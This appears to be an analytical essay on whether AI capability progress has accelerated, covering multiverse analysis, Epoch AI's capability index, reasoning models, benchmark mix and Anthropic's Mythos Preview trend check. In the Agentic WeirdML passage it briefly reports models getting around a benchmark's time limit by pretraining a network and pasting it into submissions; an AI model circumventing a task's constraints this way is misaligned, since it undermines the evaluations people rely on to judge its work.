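Simonsohn and colleagues tried their method on a disputed claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Four published critiques had each argued for a different analysis. They varied which storms to exclude, how to measure femininity, what to control for and which regression to run, which gave 1,728 combinations. Feminine names were associated with more deaths in 1,704 of them, but the effect was statistically significant in only 37.

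For the joint test, they shuffled the hurricanes' names 500 times, so that any link between names and deaths was accidental, and reran all 1,728 analyses each time. In 425 of the 500 shuffled datasets, at least 37 results were significant, the number found in the real data. The number of significant results in the real data was therefore consistent with chance, even though almost 99% of the estimates were in the same direction.

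Estimates agree readily because they all come from the same data. Simonsohn and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment that sent employers fictitious CVs, some with distinctively Black names. Applicants with those names got fewer calls in all 90 analyses, and the effect was significant in 85, far more than chance would explain. But the agreement in direction was weak evidence by itself, because all 90 estimates also had the same sign in about a quarter of the shuffled datasets.

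### When the grid contains a bad option

The method assumes that every option in the grid is reasonable. *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) shows how quickly bad options can affect most of the grid. Five choices with two options each give 32 combinations. If one option is clearly better for each choice, only one combination, or 3% of the grid, uses the better option throughout. With three options per choice, the share is 0.4%. The average result is then a poor guide to the true effect, and the size of the grid makes it look more authoritative than it is.

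Options may not be interchangeable for several reasons. Some measure the same thing less well. Del Giudice and Gangestad discuss an analysis of teenagers' well-being that included over 15,000 shortened versions of questionnaires. One full questionnaire had 25 items and a reliability of about 0.80, but they estimate that versions with one to four items would have a reliability of only 0.14 to 0.39. An index built from three benchmarks is similarly less reliable than one built from forty. Other options answer a different question, such as replacing the frontier with a single company's models. Others, such as a very short time window, are less precise.

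For example, the slope ratio for the April 2024 break ranged from 1.5 to 6.1, depending on which model came first in the data. One of the three starting points, LLaMA-65B, was far from the frontier. A grid with all three would use it in a third of its combinations, so averaging the results would give a mistake as much weight as a sound choice.

Even a sound grid does not give probabilities. Rohrer and colleagues warn that readers tend to treat the most common result as the most likely one, although adding a few near-duplicate options can make any result more common. Researchers can also still disagree about what belongs in the grid. Rohrer and colleagues describe two teams that drew specification curves from the same surveys of teenagers. One concluded that any link between digital technology and well-being was small, while the other looked at girls' use of social media and found substantial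 harm.

### Four metrics and four versions of the data

Epoch AI's April 2026 report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, applies part of this method to AI progress. It varies the measure of capability, the preparation of the data and the shape of the trend, but has no joint test. The four metrics are:

- the ECI, with an older estimate for GPT-3.5 added to extend the data back to March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's time horizons from Time Horizon 1.1
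- a mathematics index, built from the hardest level of MATH, FrontierMath, a mock AIME exam and results from MathArena, a site that tests models on mathematics competitions
- an index built from WeirdML V2, the second version of the machine-learning benchmark introduced earlier

The last two use the same S-curve as the ECI but fit it to individual questions or tasks, as Ho and colleagues had suggested.

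WeirdML needed an extra adjustment because its tasks have different floors and ceilings. In one task, models write code to predict the result of a chess game. Always guessing that White wins scores about 50%, and beating 80% seems to be very hard, according to the benchmark's page, *WeirdML*. Epoch AI rescales each score so that guessing counts as 0 and the ceiling as 1. If the floor and ceiling for this task were 50% and 80%, a score of 65% would become 0.5.

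For each metric, Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways:

| Version of the data | What counts as a data point |
|---|---|
| Record at release | Each model that beat every earlier one |
| Named releases | Each main numbered model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
| Daily maximum | The best score available on each day |
| Daily interpolated | The same, with a straight line drawn between records instead of steps |

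The daily versions stop a burst of releases from dominating the fit. On the ECI, no model set a record in the 50 weeks between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, but GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all set records within ten weeks in spring 2024. A fit to releases has more data points from those ten weeks than from GPT-4's year in the lead, while a fit to days gives that year about five times as much weight as the ten weeks.

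However, daily values add many data points without adding information. One of Epoch AI's curves uses the BIC to choose between a single line and two joined lines. To be chosen, a break must reduce the squared error by at least 28% with 17 records but by only 1% with four years of daily values, so the daily versions of this curve will nearly always include a break. This does not determine which curve ranks first, because Epoch AI ranks them by how well they predict later models.

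### From a straight line to a singularity

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each version of each metric, which makes 128 combinations. In the formulas, y is the metric and t is the number of years since the first data point.

| Curve | Formula | Implied progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump and a new pace |
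| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a breakpoint | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Pace rises, ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Pace rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Pace rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at time t₀ |

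Time horizons are on a log scale, so the single line means they grow exponentially, and the exponential curve means their growth rate also grows exponentially.

The choice of curves favours finding acceleration. Epoch AI constrained the smooth curves so that they could not bend downwards, and only the reasoning split and the piecewise line could show a slowdown. Epoch AI did not include a sigmoid like the one Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data. The comparison can therefore show that progress was faster than linear, but it was not designed to detect a plateau.

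### Predicting models the curve has not seen

A flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better than a straight line, so Epoch AI tested the curves on later data, using expanding-window cross-validation:

1. Fit each curve to the data up to a cutoff date.
2. Use it to predict the data points that come within six months of the cutoff.
3. Square the errors, average them and take the square root.
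4. Add one more data point to the fit, and repeat until the data run out.
5. Average the errors over all the cutoffs. The curve with the lowest average wins.

The first cutoff was January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. For its main test, Epoch AI measured errors six months ahead. Six months is long enough to be a real forecast and short enough to leave several cutoffs to test. Epoch AI also measured errors for the next data point alone and over three, nine and twelve months.

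The table gives an example of one round, using ECI scores that Epoch AI published later in 2026 and a cutoff of 7 August 2025, when GPT-5 was released. It compares a single line through all the records since GPT-4 with a line through only the records set by reasoning models.

| Next records | Actual score | Single line | Reasoning models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 150.3 | 150.2 | 152.6 |
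| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.6 | 154.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 155.1 | 152.4 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 156.2 | 154.3 | 157.3 |
| Typical error | | 1.8 | 1.4 |

The reasoning line scores best, but only by 0.4 points, and the 90% intervals on these scores extend about two or three points either way. If the test had covered only the next release, the single line would have been clearly better, with an error of 0.1 against 2.3.

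Epoch AI handled such narrow wins with a leave-one-out rule. It dropped each data point in turn, or each continuous tenth of the daily data, and checked whether a different curve then came first. Any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best performers. In the example, leaving GPT-5.2 Pro out of the test changes the errors to 1.4 for the single line and 1.6 for the reasoning line. One such reversal is enough with 20 or fewer data points, so the single line would join the set. Epoch AI describes the rule as approximate, and it does not provide a confidence level.

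Cross-validation also removes less hindsight than it appears to. Epoch AI chose its list of curves in 2026, when it already knew that reasoning models had arrived in September 2024 and done well. A forecaster in June 2024 could have fitted a quadratic but would have had no reason to draw a separate line for a kind of model that did not exist yet. The ECI scores also contain some hindsight. Epoch AI fits all models jointly, so new results can slightly change the scores of models released before the cutoff.

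### Three accelerations and one straight line

Progress sped up on three of the four metrics: the ECI, time horizons and mathematics. The reasoning split fitted best across these three. It showed a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, then a trend two to three times as steep as that of non-reasoning models. The single line fitted best on WeirdML, the fourth metric. Epoch AI found that these broad conclusions held in all four versions of the data.

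This is stronger evidence of an acceleration than a single break test, because the faster curves also predicted later models better. But the metrics are not independent, so agreement among three of the four is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, as was true of the 1,704 analyses out of 1,728. Most of the same leading models appear in all four metrics, and the ECI includes several of the mathematics benchmarks, as well as WeirdML. If a few models released in late 2024 happened to be unusually good, several metrics would show an acceleration at the same time.

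The two- to threefold figure compares reasoning models with non-reasoning models, whereas the earlier slope ratio of 1.85 compared the frontier before and after a date. In Epoch AI's later figures, reasoning models at the frontier gained 14 index points a year and non-reasoning models gained 6, a ratio of about 2.3. The non-reasoning line runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so it includes the year when GPT-4 had no serious rival.

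Starting the non-reasoning line at Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 raises its slope from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year and lowers the ratio to 1.3. Both start dates are reasonable, since GPT-4's long lead was real and adding GPT-3.5, as Epoch AI did in April, brings the slope back to about 6. But during 2024, non-reasoning models improved almost as fast as reasoning models have since. The evidence therefore supports the jump in level more strongly than the idea that reasoning models alone made the trend steeper.

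Epoch AI is cautious about the cause for a related reason. Around the same time, companies were also using more computing power to run each model and more reinforcement learning in training, including on some models that do not count as reasoning models. Splitting the data by model type cannot separate the effects of these changes. When the data contain only record holders, every record from 12 September 2024 onwards belongs to a reasoning model. The curve is then two unconnected lines with a break on that date, and it does not compare the two kinds of model released at the same time.

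### Why WeirdML might be different

In WeirdML, a model receives an unusual dataset and must write a program that learns from it. The model gets five submissions, with feedback on accuracy after each of the first four, and its best submission counts. Each program must finish within 120 seconds on a single graphics processor with 12 gigabytes of memory. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on working under such limits and without outside tools. The three metrics that accelerated consist largely of mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked automatically during training.

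*Agentic WeirdML* partly tests this explanation. It uses the same 17 tasks but lets models work as agents, which can explore the training data and try out code before submitting. GPT-5.5's score rose from 84.9% under the standard rules to 88.3%, and Claude Opus 4.7's rose from 76.4% to 87.9%. In some tasks, both models got around the time limit by training a network beforehand and pasting the result into their submission, though this made no clear difference to their scores.

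The standard set-up lowers Opus 4.7's score by 11.5 points and GPT-5.5's by 3.4. Nobody has run the older models as agents, so it is unknown whether progress on the agentic version sped up in 2024. The benchmark may soon stop being useful for new models, because the best scores ever recorded on each task average only 92.3%.

A simpler explanation is that the data start too late. WeirdML includes no models from before mid-2023, because most earlier models could not process enough text at once to attempt the tasks. Epoch AI therefore has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. If the index was really rising by 8 points a year, and that year had five evenly spaced records with typical errors of 3 points each, the measured slope could easily be anywhere from 1 to 15 points a year. Even a later doubling of pace might then go undetected. The WeirdML result is consistent with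 an acceleration, and is only weak evidence that the acceleration was confined to certain skills.

### Curves that agree now and diverge later

Several of the accelerating curves did about as well as the reasoning split on individual metrics, so Epoch AI could not identify a precise growth rate. This matters to forecasters because different curves can fit the same data. For example, if a hypothetical index stood at 120 in year 0, 132 in year 2 and 152 in year 4, four of the shapes could pass exactly through all three points.

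| Curve | Year 3 | Year 4.5 | Year 6 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lines meeting in year 2 | 142 | 157 | 172 | 192 |
| Quadratic | 141 | 158 | 180 | 216 |
| Exponential | 141 | 159 | 185 | 241 |
| Hyperbolic | 141 | 159 | 192 | 312 |

The curves differ by less than two points at year 3 and by a little over two points six months after the last data point. Errors of 2 or 3 points in the scores could hide both differences. Four years out, the highest forecast is 120 points above the lowest, and the hyperbolic curve becomes infinite in year 10. So a six-month test is good at ruling out a constant pace if progress has sped up a lot, but poor at distinguishing between kinds of acceleration. Longer horizons would separate the curves better, but four years of data contain few independent twelve-month forecasts.

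### What a fuller grid would vary

Epoch AI kept the benchmarks inside each index fixed. Switching from the ECI to the mathematics index changes them all at once, so that comparison can't show which ones matter. The random subsets described earlier varied the benchmarks, but only for estimates of the average slope. Epoch AI also did not vary the starting date systematically, although the slope before the break depends heavily on it.

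A fuller grid should estimate the same quantity in every cell. For the slope ratio of the ECI, it might look like this:

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | All 41, or all but one | 42 |
| Link from capability to score | S-curve, or a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% | 2 |
| Version of the data | Epoch AI's four | 4 |
| First date | December 2021 or March 2023 | 2 |
| Change of pace | Joined lines at the best date, joined lines at 12 September 2024, or separate lines on either side of that date | 3 |

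That makes 42 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 2,016 slope ratios. They require 84 refits of the index, because the last three choices reuse the same scores. The original least-squares method could produce them in perhaps ten minutes. Trying every subset of the 41 benchmarks that Epoch AI uses would take about 2.2 trillion refits, so an analyst who wanted to remove several benchmarks at once would have to sample subsets.

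Epoch AI has already sorted its benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, so whole categories can be removed too. An index without mathematics measures something different from general capability, so by Del Giudice and Gangestad's reasoning it belongs in a separate grid. Removing each category in turn would add four grids of 48 ratios each. The existing mathematics and software versions of the ECI can't replace these refits, because Epoch AI takes their benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index.

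Removing one of the 41 benchmarks usually changes little, so most of the 2,016 ratios would come from near-copies of the full index and would cluster whether or not that index was right. Comparing the options within each choice would be more useful. If the ratio barely changed when benchmarks were dropped but changed a lot with the first date, better scores for models from 2022 and 2023 would do more to settle the question than new benchmarks.

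The joint test would also have to differ from the one for hurricanes, because shuffling release dates would remove all progress, and the test is meant to check whether progress was steady. An analyst could instead fit a straight line to the index, add random scatter like that in the real data, and run the full grid on thousands of these artificial histories. The p-value would be the share of histories with a median slope ratio at least as high as the real one. If the test included time horizons and mathematics, each artificial model would need correlated errors across the metrics, since a model that does unexpectedly well on one tends to do well on the others.

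## Reasoning models and the share of mathematics and code in an index

Reasoning models have improved by 14 ECI points a year, and non-reasoning models by 6. If this gap reflects general ability, the pace of progress has more than doubled in most of what models do, but some of the gap may come from which tasks the index includes. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answers, because a model can then attempt a problem thousands of times and learn from the attempts that succeed. Mathematics and code suit this kind of training and are also easy to turn into benchmarks. Epoch AI cautions that progress may have sped up less on work whose results are harder to check than on the metrics in its April test.

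### What reasoning training adds to a score

Some companies have released closely related models with and without long reasoning. Epoch AI's scores for four such pairs give a rough measure of how much training for long reasoning raises scores.

| Without long reasoning | With long reasoning | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024: 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025: 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, December 2024: 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, January 2025: 136.2 | 1.0 |
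| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025: 137.1 | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025: 142.0 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct, July 2025: 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025: 144.8 | 5.7 |

In three of the pairs the gap is 5 to 7 points, or about five months of progress at 14 points a year. If the two kinds of model had improved at 14 and 6 points a year, the gap would have widened by about 4 points between January and July 2025, but it didn't. Four pairs are too few to rule out some widening, especially since most of the scores are uncertain by at least 2 points either way. The later non-reasoning models may also have had more reinforcement learning than the earlier ones. Still, the pairs suggest that reasoning training gave models a large one-off gain, and that comparing the two rates exaggerates the difference in pace.

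The pairs can't show how general the gain was, because a model could gain 6 points by improving a little at everything or by improving enormously at mathematics only.

### How the mix of tasks changes a slope ratio

Suppose an index is a weighted average in which mathematics and code have weight w and everything else has weight 1 − w. At first all fields improve by one unit a year, so the index does too. Then the pace doubles in mathematics and code and stays the same elsewhere. The index now rises by 2w + (1 − w) = 1 + w units a year, so its slope ratio is 1 + w.

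If mathematics and code sped up by a factor k and no other field changed pace, the slope ratio is 1 + w(k − 1). The last column of the table gives the k needed to produce the ratio of 1.85 that Epoch AI found for the 2024 break.

| Weight of mathematics and code | Slope ratio if their pace doubles | Speed-up needed for a ratio of 1.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.9 | 1.9 times |
| 60% | 1.6 | 2.4 times |
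| 40% | 1.4 | 3.1 times |
| 20% | 1.2 | 5.3 times |

Two analysts could therefore look at the same models and correctly report either a near-doubling of progress or a rise of a fifth, depending on the index each used.

The example assumes that all fields improved equally fast before the change. If mathematics and code were already improving twice as fast as the rest, they would account for two-thirds of the index's growth at a weight of 50%, and doubling their pace would produce a ratio of 1.67 instead of 1.5. The ratio depends on their share of the earlier growth, which can be well above their share of the benchmarks.

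### The mix in the Epoch index

Nobody sets w in the ECI. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the index gives more weight to the benchmarks that carry the most signal, and the equation behind it shows roughly what that means. Suppose benchmark b on its own would imply a capability C_b for some model. If the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes are held fixed, the original least-squares fit gives the model approximately the weighted average of these values, with weights

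w_b ∝ [α_b p_b (1 − p_b)]²

where α_b is the benchmark slope and p_b is the model's expected score. Steep benchmarks count for more, and benchmarks on which the model scores near 0% or 100% count for almost nothing. For a model at 145.4, the difficulty that WeirdML and ARC-AGI share, the steeper ARC-AGI has about seven times the weight of WeirdML. For a model at 160, which should score about 96% on ARC-AGI, WeirdML has more than two and a half times the weight of ARC-AGI. The Bayesian version also gives less weight to noisy benchmarks.

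The effective mix therefore changes as models improve, and counting benchmarks gives only a first approximation. The pool has changed too. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives 59 in the current fit, up from the 41 on its overview page. These are the 13 that Epoch AI runs itself:

| Field | Benchmarks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 (old and new versions), FrontierMath Tier 4 (old and new versions), MATH Level 5, mock AIME | 6 |
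| Code | SWE-bench Verified, MirrorCode | 2 |
| Games and puzzles | Chess Puzzles, Mystery Game Puzzles, EBR-bench | 3 |
| Science questions | GPQA Diamond | 1 |
| Factual recall | SimpleQA Verified | 1 |

Mathematics and code make up 8 of the 13 entries, or 62%. FrontierMath accounts for four of them because the old and new versions of each part both count. This resembles the splitting problem described earlier, though it is less serious if few models have scores on both versions. Counting FrontierMath once would reduce the share to 50%.

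The other 46 benchmarks come from external leaderboards and are more varied. They include Aider Polyglot (code editing), the ARC-AGI puzzles, BALROG (game playing) and APEX-Agents (professional work). If a quarter to a half of the 46 test mathematics or code, those fields make up 34% to 53% of the whole pool. By the formula above, progress in them would have had to speed up by a factor of 2.6 to 3.5 to produce the 2024 break by itself.

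The ECI may have sped up only because of its mathematics and code. If so, its acceleration should have been clearly smaller than that of the mathematics index. Epoch AI's April test gives a single range of two to three times for all the accelerating metrics, which is too wide to show whether it was.

The share of tasks that a program can check is much higher than the share that are mathematics or code. Chess puzzles have a best move, GPQA has an answer key, and in MirrorCode models rebuild existing programs, so their output can be compared with the original. Benchmark designers like such tasks, and companies like to train on them, because they can be checked automatically. If reinforcement learning sped up progress on all checkable tasks and no others, the relevant w for the ECI might be 90% or more, and a ratio of 1.85 would be very little evidence about progress on other work.

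In July 2026, Bogaart and colleagues reported that Epoch AI had begun tracking nine more benchmarks in June, covering fields such as forecasting, cybersecurity and research-level physics, and then another 13, seven of which fed into the ECI. Few models from before 2024 are ever likely to be scored on these benchmarks, so adding them can do little to correct the slope before the break.

### One general ability or several

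If a single ability determined every score, the share of mathematics and code in an index would hardly matter, because models that improved at mathematics would improve at other tasks too. Benchmarks from different categories correlate nearly as well (0.68) as those from the same category (0.79), which is good evidence for a strong common factor. Epoch AI also found a median correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and the ECI. However, the lowest was 0.46, and these figures are somewhat inflated because each benchmark helps determine the index.

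Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Greg Burnham (2025), looked for further factors using principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of benchmarks that account for most of the variation between models. One component was very large, a second was borderline significant, and the rest looked like noise. Burnham first described the second as "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision… and also bad at math?" and named it after Anthropic's Claude models. It puts mathematics and agentic work at opposite ends, which complicates any analysis that treats mathematics and code as one block, including the 1 + w example.

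Other studies disagree about the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* reports that in 2023 Burnell and colleagues found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilic found only one. It attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests, since a factor analysis cannot find an ability that the tests don't measure.

The four-axis Bayesian version of the ECI, published in 2026, separates abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. It predicted left-out scores much better than a single number did. But only 6% of the possible scores existed, and the fit settled on one set of axes only after its makers added assumptions, such as that each new release in a model family tends to be better than the last. The evidence for several abilities is therefore stronger than the evidence for exactly four. Epoch AI's *9 big questions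 benchmarks can help answer* includes the question of why scores correlate across fields.

Even a near-perfect correlation would not show that progress sped up equally everywhere. Suppose six models come out a year apart, and capability in two fields rises like this:

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Everything else | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

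The pace of progress doubles after the third model in the first field and stays constant in the second. The models rank in the same order in both fields, so the rank correlation is 1, and the Pearson correlation is still 0.99.

Estimating the slope ratio separately for each field would be more informative. Epoch AI's mathematics and software versions of the ECI can't be compared in points a year, but comparing their slope ratios could still show whether mathematics sped up more than software. A version that leaves out both fields would be the most useful addition.

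### Whether benchmark choice created the acceleration

A change in the mix of tasks could make an index rise faster even if progress did not speed up in any field. The 2026 essay that compared the ECI to IQ argues that researchers design and use benchmarks that can distinguish between current models, so the benchmarks change along with the models they measure. Reasoning models appeared in 2024, as did many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning.

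For example, suppose models improve by 2 units a year in reasoning and 1 unit a year in factual recall. If the older benchmarks depend 80% on recall and 20% on reasoning, an index built on them rises by 1.2 units a year. If the newer ones depend 20% on recall and 80% on reasoning, the index rises by 1.8 units a year. The slope ratio is 1.5, although the models' rate of improvement in each skill hasn't changed.

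The essay suggests that METR's time horizons share this distortion. METR's suite combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the trend steepens at about the point where models finish the short tasks and move on to the longer ones. Longer tasks may separate models more sharply because they involve more steps. Raising the success rate on each step from 95% to 98% raises the chance of completing ten steps from 60% to 82%. If so, the ECI and the time horizons agree about 2024 because both switched to tests that suited reasoning models, and their agreement is not independent evidence.

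Some of the data fit this account. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, and WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallow slope, showed no acceleration. But steeper slopes alone do not distort the ECI, because the fit estimates each benchmark's slope and allows for it. The distortion requires either a change in the skills the benchmarks test, as in the example, or S-curves whose shapes differ in ways the equation cannot represent. The essay argues that both are likely but describes the evidence as far from conclusive.

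The case against the time horizons is weaker. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, which should have made horizons grow unusually fast while the frontier was crossing it, mostly between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. If that stretch had caused the acceleration, growth should have slowed afterwards, but it did not. Their result does not rule out the essay's more specific claim about how sharply short and long tasks separate models.

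A reader of the essay replied that its argument could be tested by scoring each model only on benchmarks older than the model, which nobody could have chosen in response to it. Other tests would let a benchmark's slope differ between models released before and after it, or refit the index with a different curve. The essay's author expected the acceleration to remain with a new curve and to shrink only slightly with older benchmarks. He would not treat those results as proof that the acceleration was real, but thought that its disappearance would be strong evidence against it.

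The test could check the jump in 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, much better than the pace of progress since. OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, before FrontierMath and the mock AIME came out, so its score would depend on older benchmarks such as MATH and ARC-AGI. If o1-mini still scored well above its predecessors, new benchmarks could not be the reason. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the rule is too lenient, because it would allow benchmarks that researchers had built with earlier reasoning models in mind. Using only benchmarks released by August 2024 would fix that, but recent models have saturated many of them, so the test would measure those models poorly.

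There is also a case for letting the index shift towards reasoning. Harder work may require more of it, as the essay acknowledges, and an index that kept testing recall would miss what had changed.

### Progress on work that is harder to check

Tasks that no program can mark provide more direct evidence. METR included some in its November 2026 update, and Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, describes two. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move to more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

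These results show that the ability to finish very long coding tasks does not carry over fully to research judgement, but they don't show how fast that judgement is improving. Models could have come much closer to designing a useful evaluation since 2024 and still scored zero. This is the same floor effect that hides progress on any hard benchmark.

Data from real work inside AI companies cover changes over time, but only for a short period. Naam compares time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with the length of tasks that models complete at 80% success inside two companies, and finds the extrapolations 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. If these factors were constant, they would not affect the growth rate, but Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. That supports the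 view that benchmarks overstate the pace of progress on messier work, unless staff were giving the better models harder tasks.

The Remote Labor Index provides contrary evidence. It contains 240 freelance projects from 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the fields include architecture, graphic design, animation and audio, and that human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, reported an initial rate of 2.5%. Eight months later, the rate was 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance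 jobs*. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026.

In percentage points, the rate of progress seems to have tripled, from 1.7 a month over the first eight months to 5 a month over the next five. Most of that increase comes from the S-curve. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose by about 29% a month in the first period and 30% in the second, so progress on the ECI's scale was fast and nearly constant. The starting point is also uncertain, because 2.5% of 240 projects is only six, which could have been three or ten with slightly different luck.

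The mid-2026 results also allow a comparison with the ECI.

| Model | ECI | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 6.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 16.1% |

An index made mostly of checkable tasks ranks these four models in nearly the same order as their results on work that people have to judge. The exception is Claude Opus 4.8, which beat GPT-5.5 on that work despite a lower ECI. This fits Burnham's second component, but the difference is only about five projects and could easily be chance.

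So recent gains extend beyond mathematics and code, though some of the rise on the Remote Labor Index may not come from the models. The Center for AI Safety paired newer models with stronger scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a project. Agents can also do part of the work in fields such as web development and computer-aided design by writing code. Freelance projects come with a clear brief, and Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, consider the index's tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over whole jobs, although they expect progress on it to go along with real usefulness.

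The Remote Labor Index began a year after the first reasoning models, so it cannot show whether progress on this kind of work sped up in 2024. Testing GPT-4 and its successors on the same projects would not help much, because these models would probably fail almost all of them. Measuring the rate of progress before reasoning models would require easier projects that models from 2023 sometimes completed, with people judging the results in the same way.

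## Was Claude Mythos Preview on trend?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and gave access only to selected technology and cybersecurity companies. That spring, some analysts concluded from its benchmark scores that AI had made more than half a year of progress in those two months. Others, relying largely on the same scores, concluded that the model was close to the trend.

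The dispute matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is met if AI makes roughly two years of progress in one year and the likely cause is AI automating AI research. Anthropic introduced a check for such a speed-up in the Mythos Preview system card. It publishes a system card with each major release to report the model's abilities and risks.

### How Anthropic builds its index

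The check uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. It has the same S-shaped formula, but Anthropic fits it to its own results and Epoch AI's public scores together. The April version covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. The same model with and without written-out reasoning counts as two entries, and the trend uses whichever configuration scores highest.

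Only a few models and benchmarks link the two halves of the data, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores directly with Epoch AI's. Most of the benchmarks are also too easy for Mythos Preview, which makes its score less certain than those of earlier models.

Anthropic worried most about the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. It used the capability benchmarks its staff regularly track, and acknowledged that this too is a selection. The slope ratio stayed relatively stable when Anthropic removed families of benchmarks or groups of models. Anthropic also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model looks like a break from the trend when it first comes out.

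### Three breakpoints and one new model

Anthropic calculates the slope ratio from its own frontier models only. It put the breakpoint at each of the three that preceded Mythos Preview in turn. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a web summary of the system card, lists the results:

| Breakpoint | Frontier models after it | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
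| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

A doubling of pace falls inside this range, so the choice of breakpoint determines whether Anthropic's progress appears to have passed the threshold.

The ratio of 4.28 is the least reliable, because the later slope depends on one model and a 61-day gap. If Mythos Preview had come out a month later with the same score, the ratio would have been about 2.9. The date assigned to Mythos Preview is also debatable. *How good is Mythos?*, a blog post from May, points out that analysts date other models from their general release, while Mythos Preview was still unavailable to the public four weeks after its announcement.

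Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upwards but denied that AI was the cause. The researchers involved told Anthropic that they had made the key advances without much help from AI, though the company could not publish the details. Anthropic also noted that any help would have come from earlier models, since Mythos Preview could not have contributed to the work that produced it.

Anthropic staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. According to Anthropic, doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times that uplift, because research also needs computing power. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, this implies that a fourfold uplift speeds progress up by only 1.3 times. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites a higher estimate of 1.75 times from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which implies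 that an uplift of about 5.6 times would double the pace. Both estimates support Anthropic's conclusion that the uplift is too small to double the pace of progress, but the second leaves a much smaller margin.

### A line through eight models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April and conceded that it was weaker than Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). The Opus 4.7 system card compared both models with a line through Anthropic's eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose by about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, within the error bars, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it.

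At 13.6 points a year, 5.8 points of progress takes 0.43 years, so Mythos Preview arrived about five months early. It came two months after Opus 4.6, which means about seven months of progress in two. Many accounts of the dispute are confusing because some count months ahead of the trend and others count months of progress since the last model.

Whether a 5.8-point gap is unusual depends on how closely the earlier models follow the line. Suppose the eight models were evenly spaced over two years. If they typically missed the line by 1 point, the next model should be within about 3 points of it 95% of the time, and Mythos Preview would be well outside that range. If they typically missed by 2 points, the range would be about 6 points either way, and Mythos Preview would be just inside it. Even with 1-point errors, the slope could be about 12 to 15 points a year, which would put the model three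 and a half to seven months ahead of the trend.

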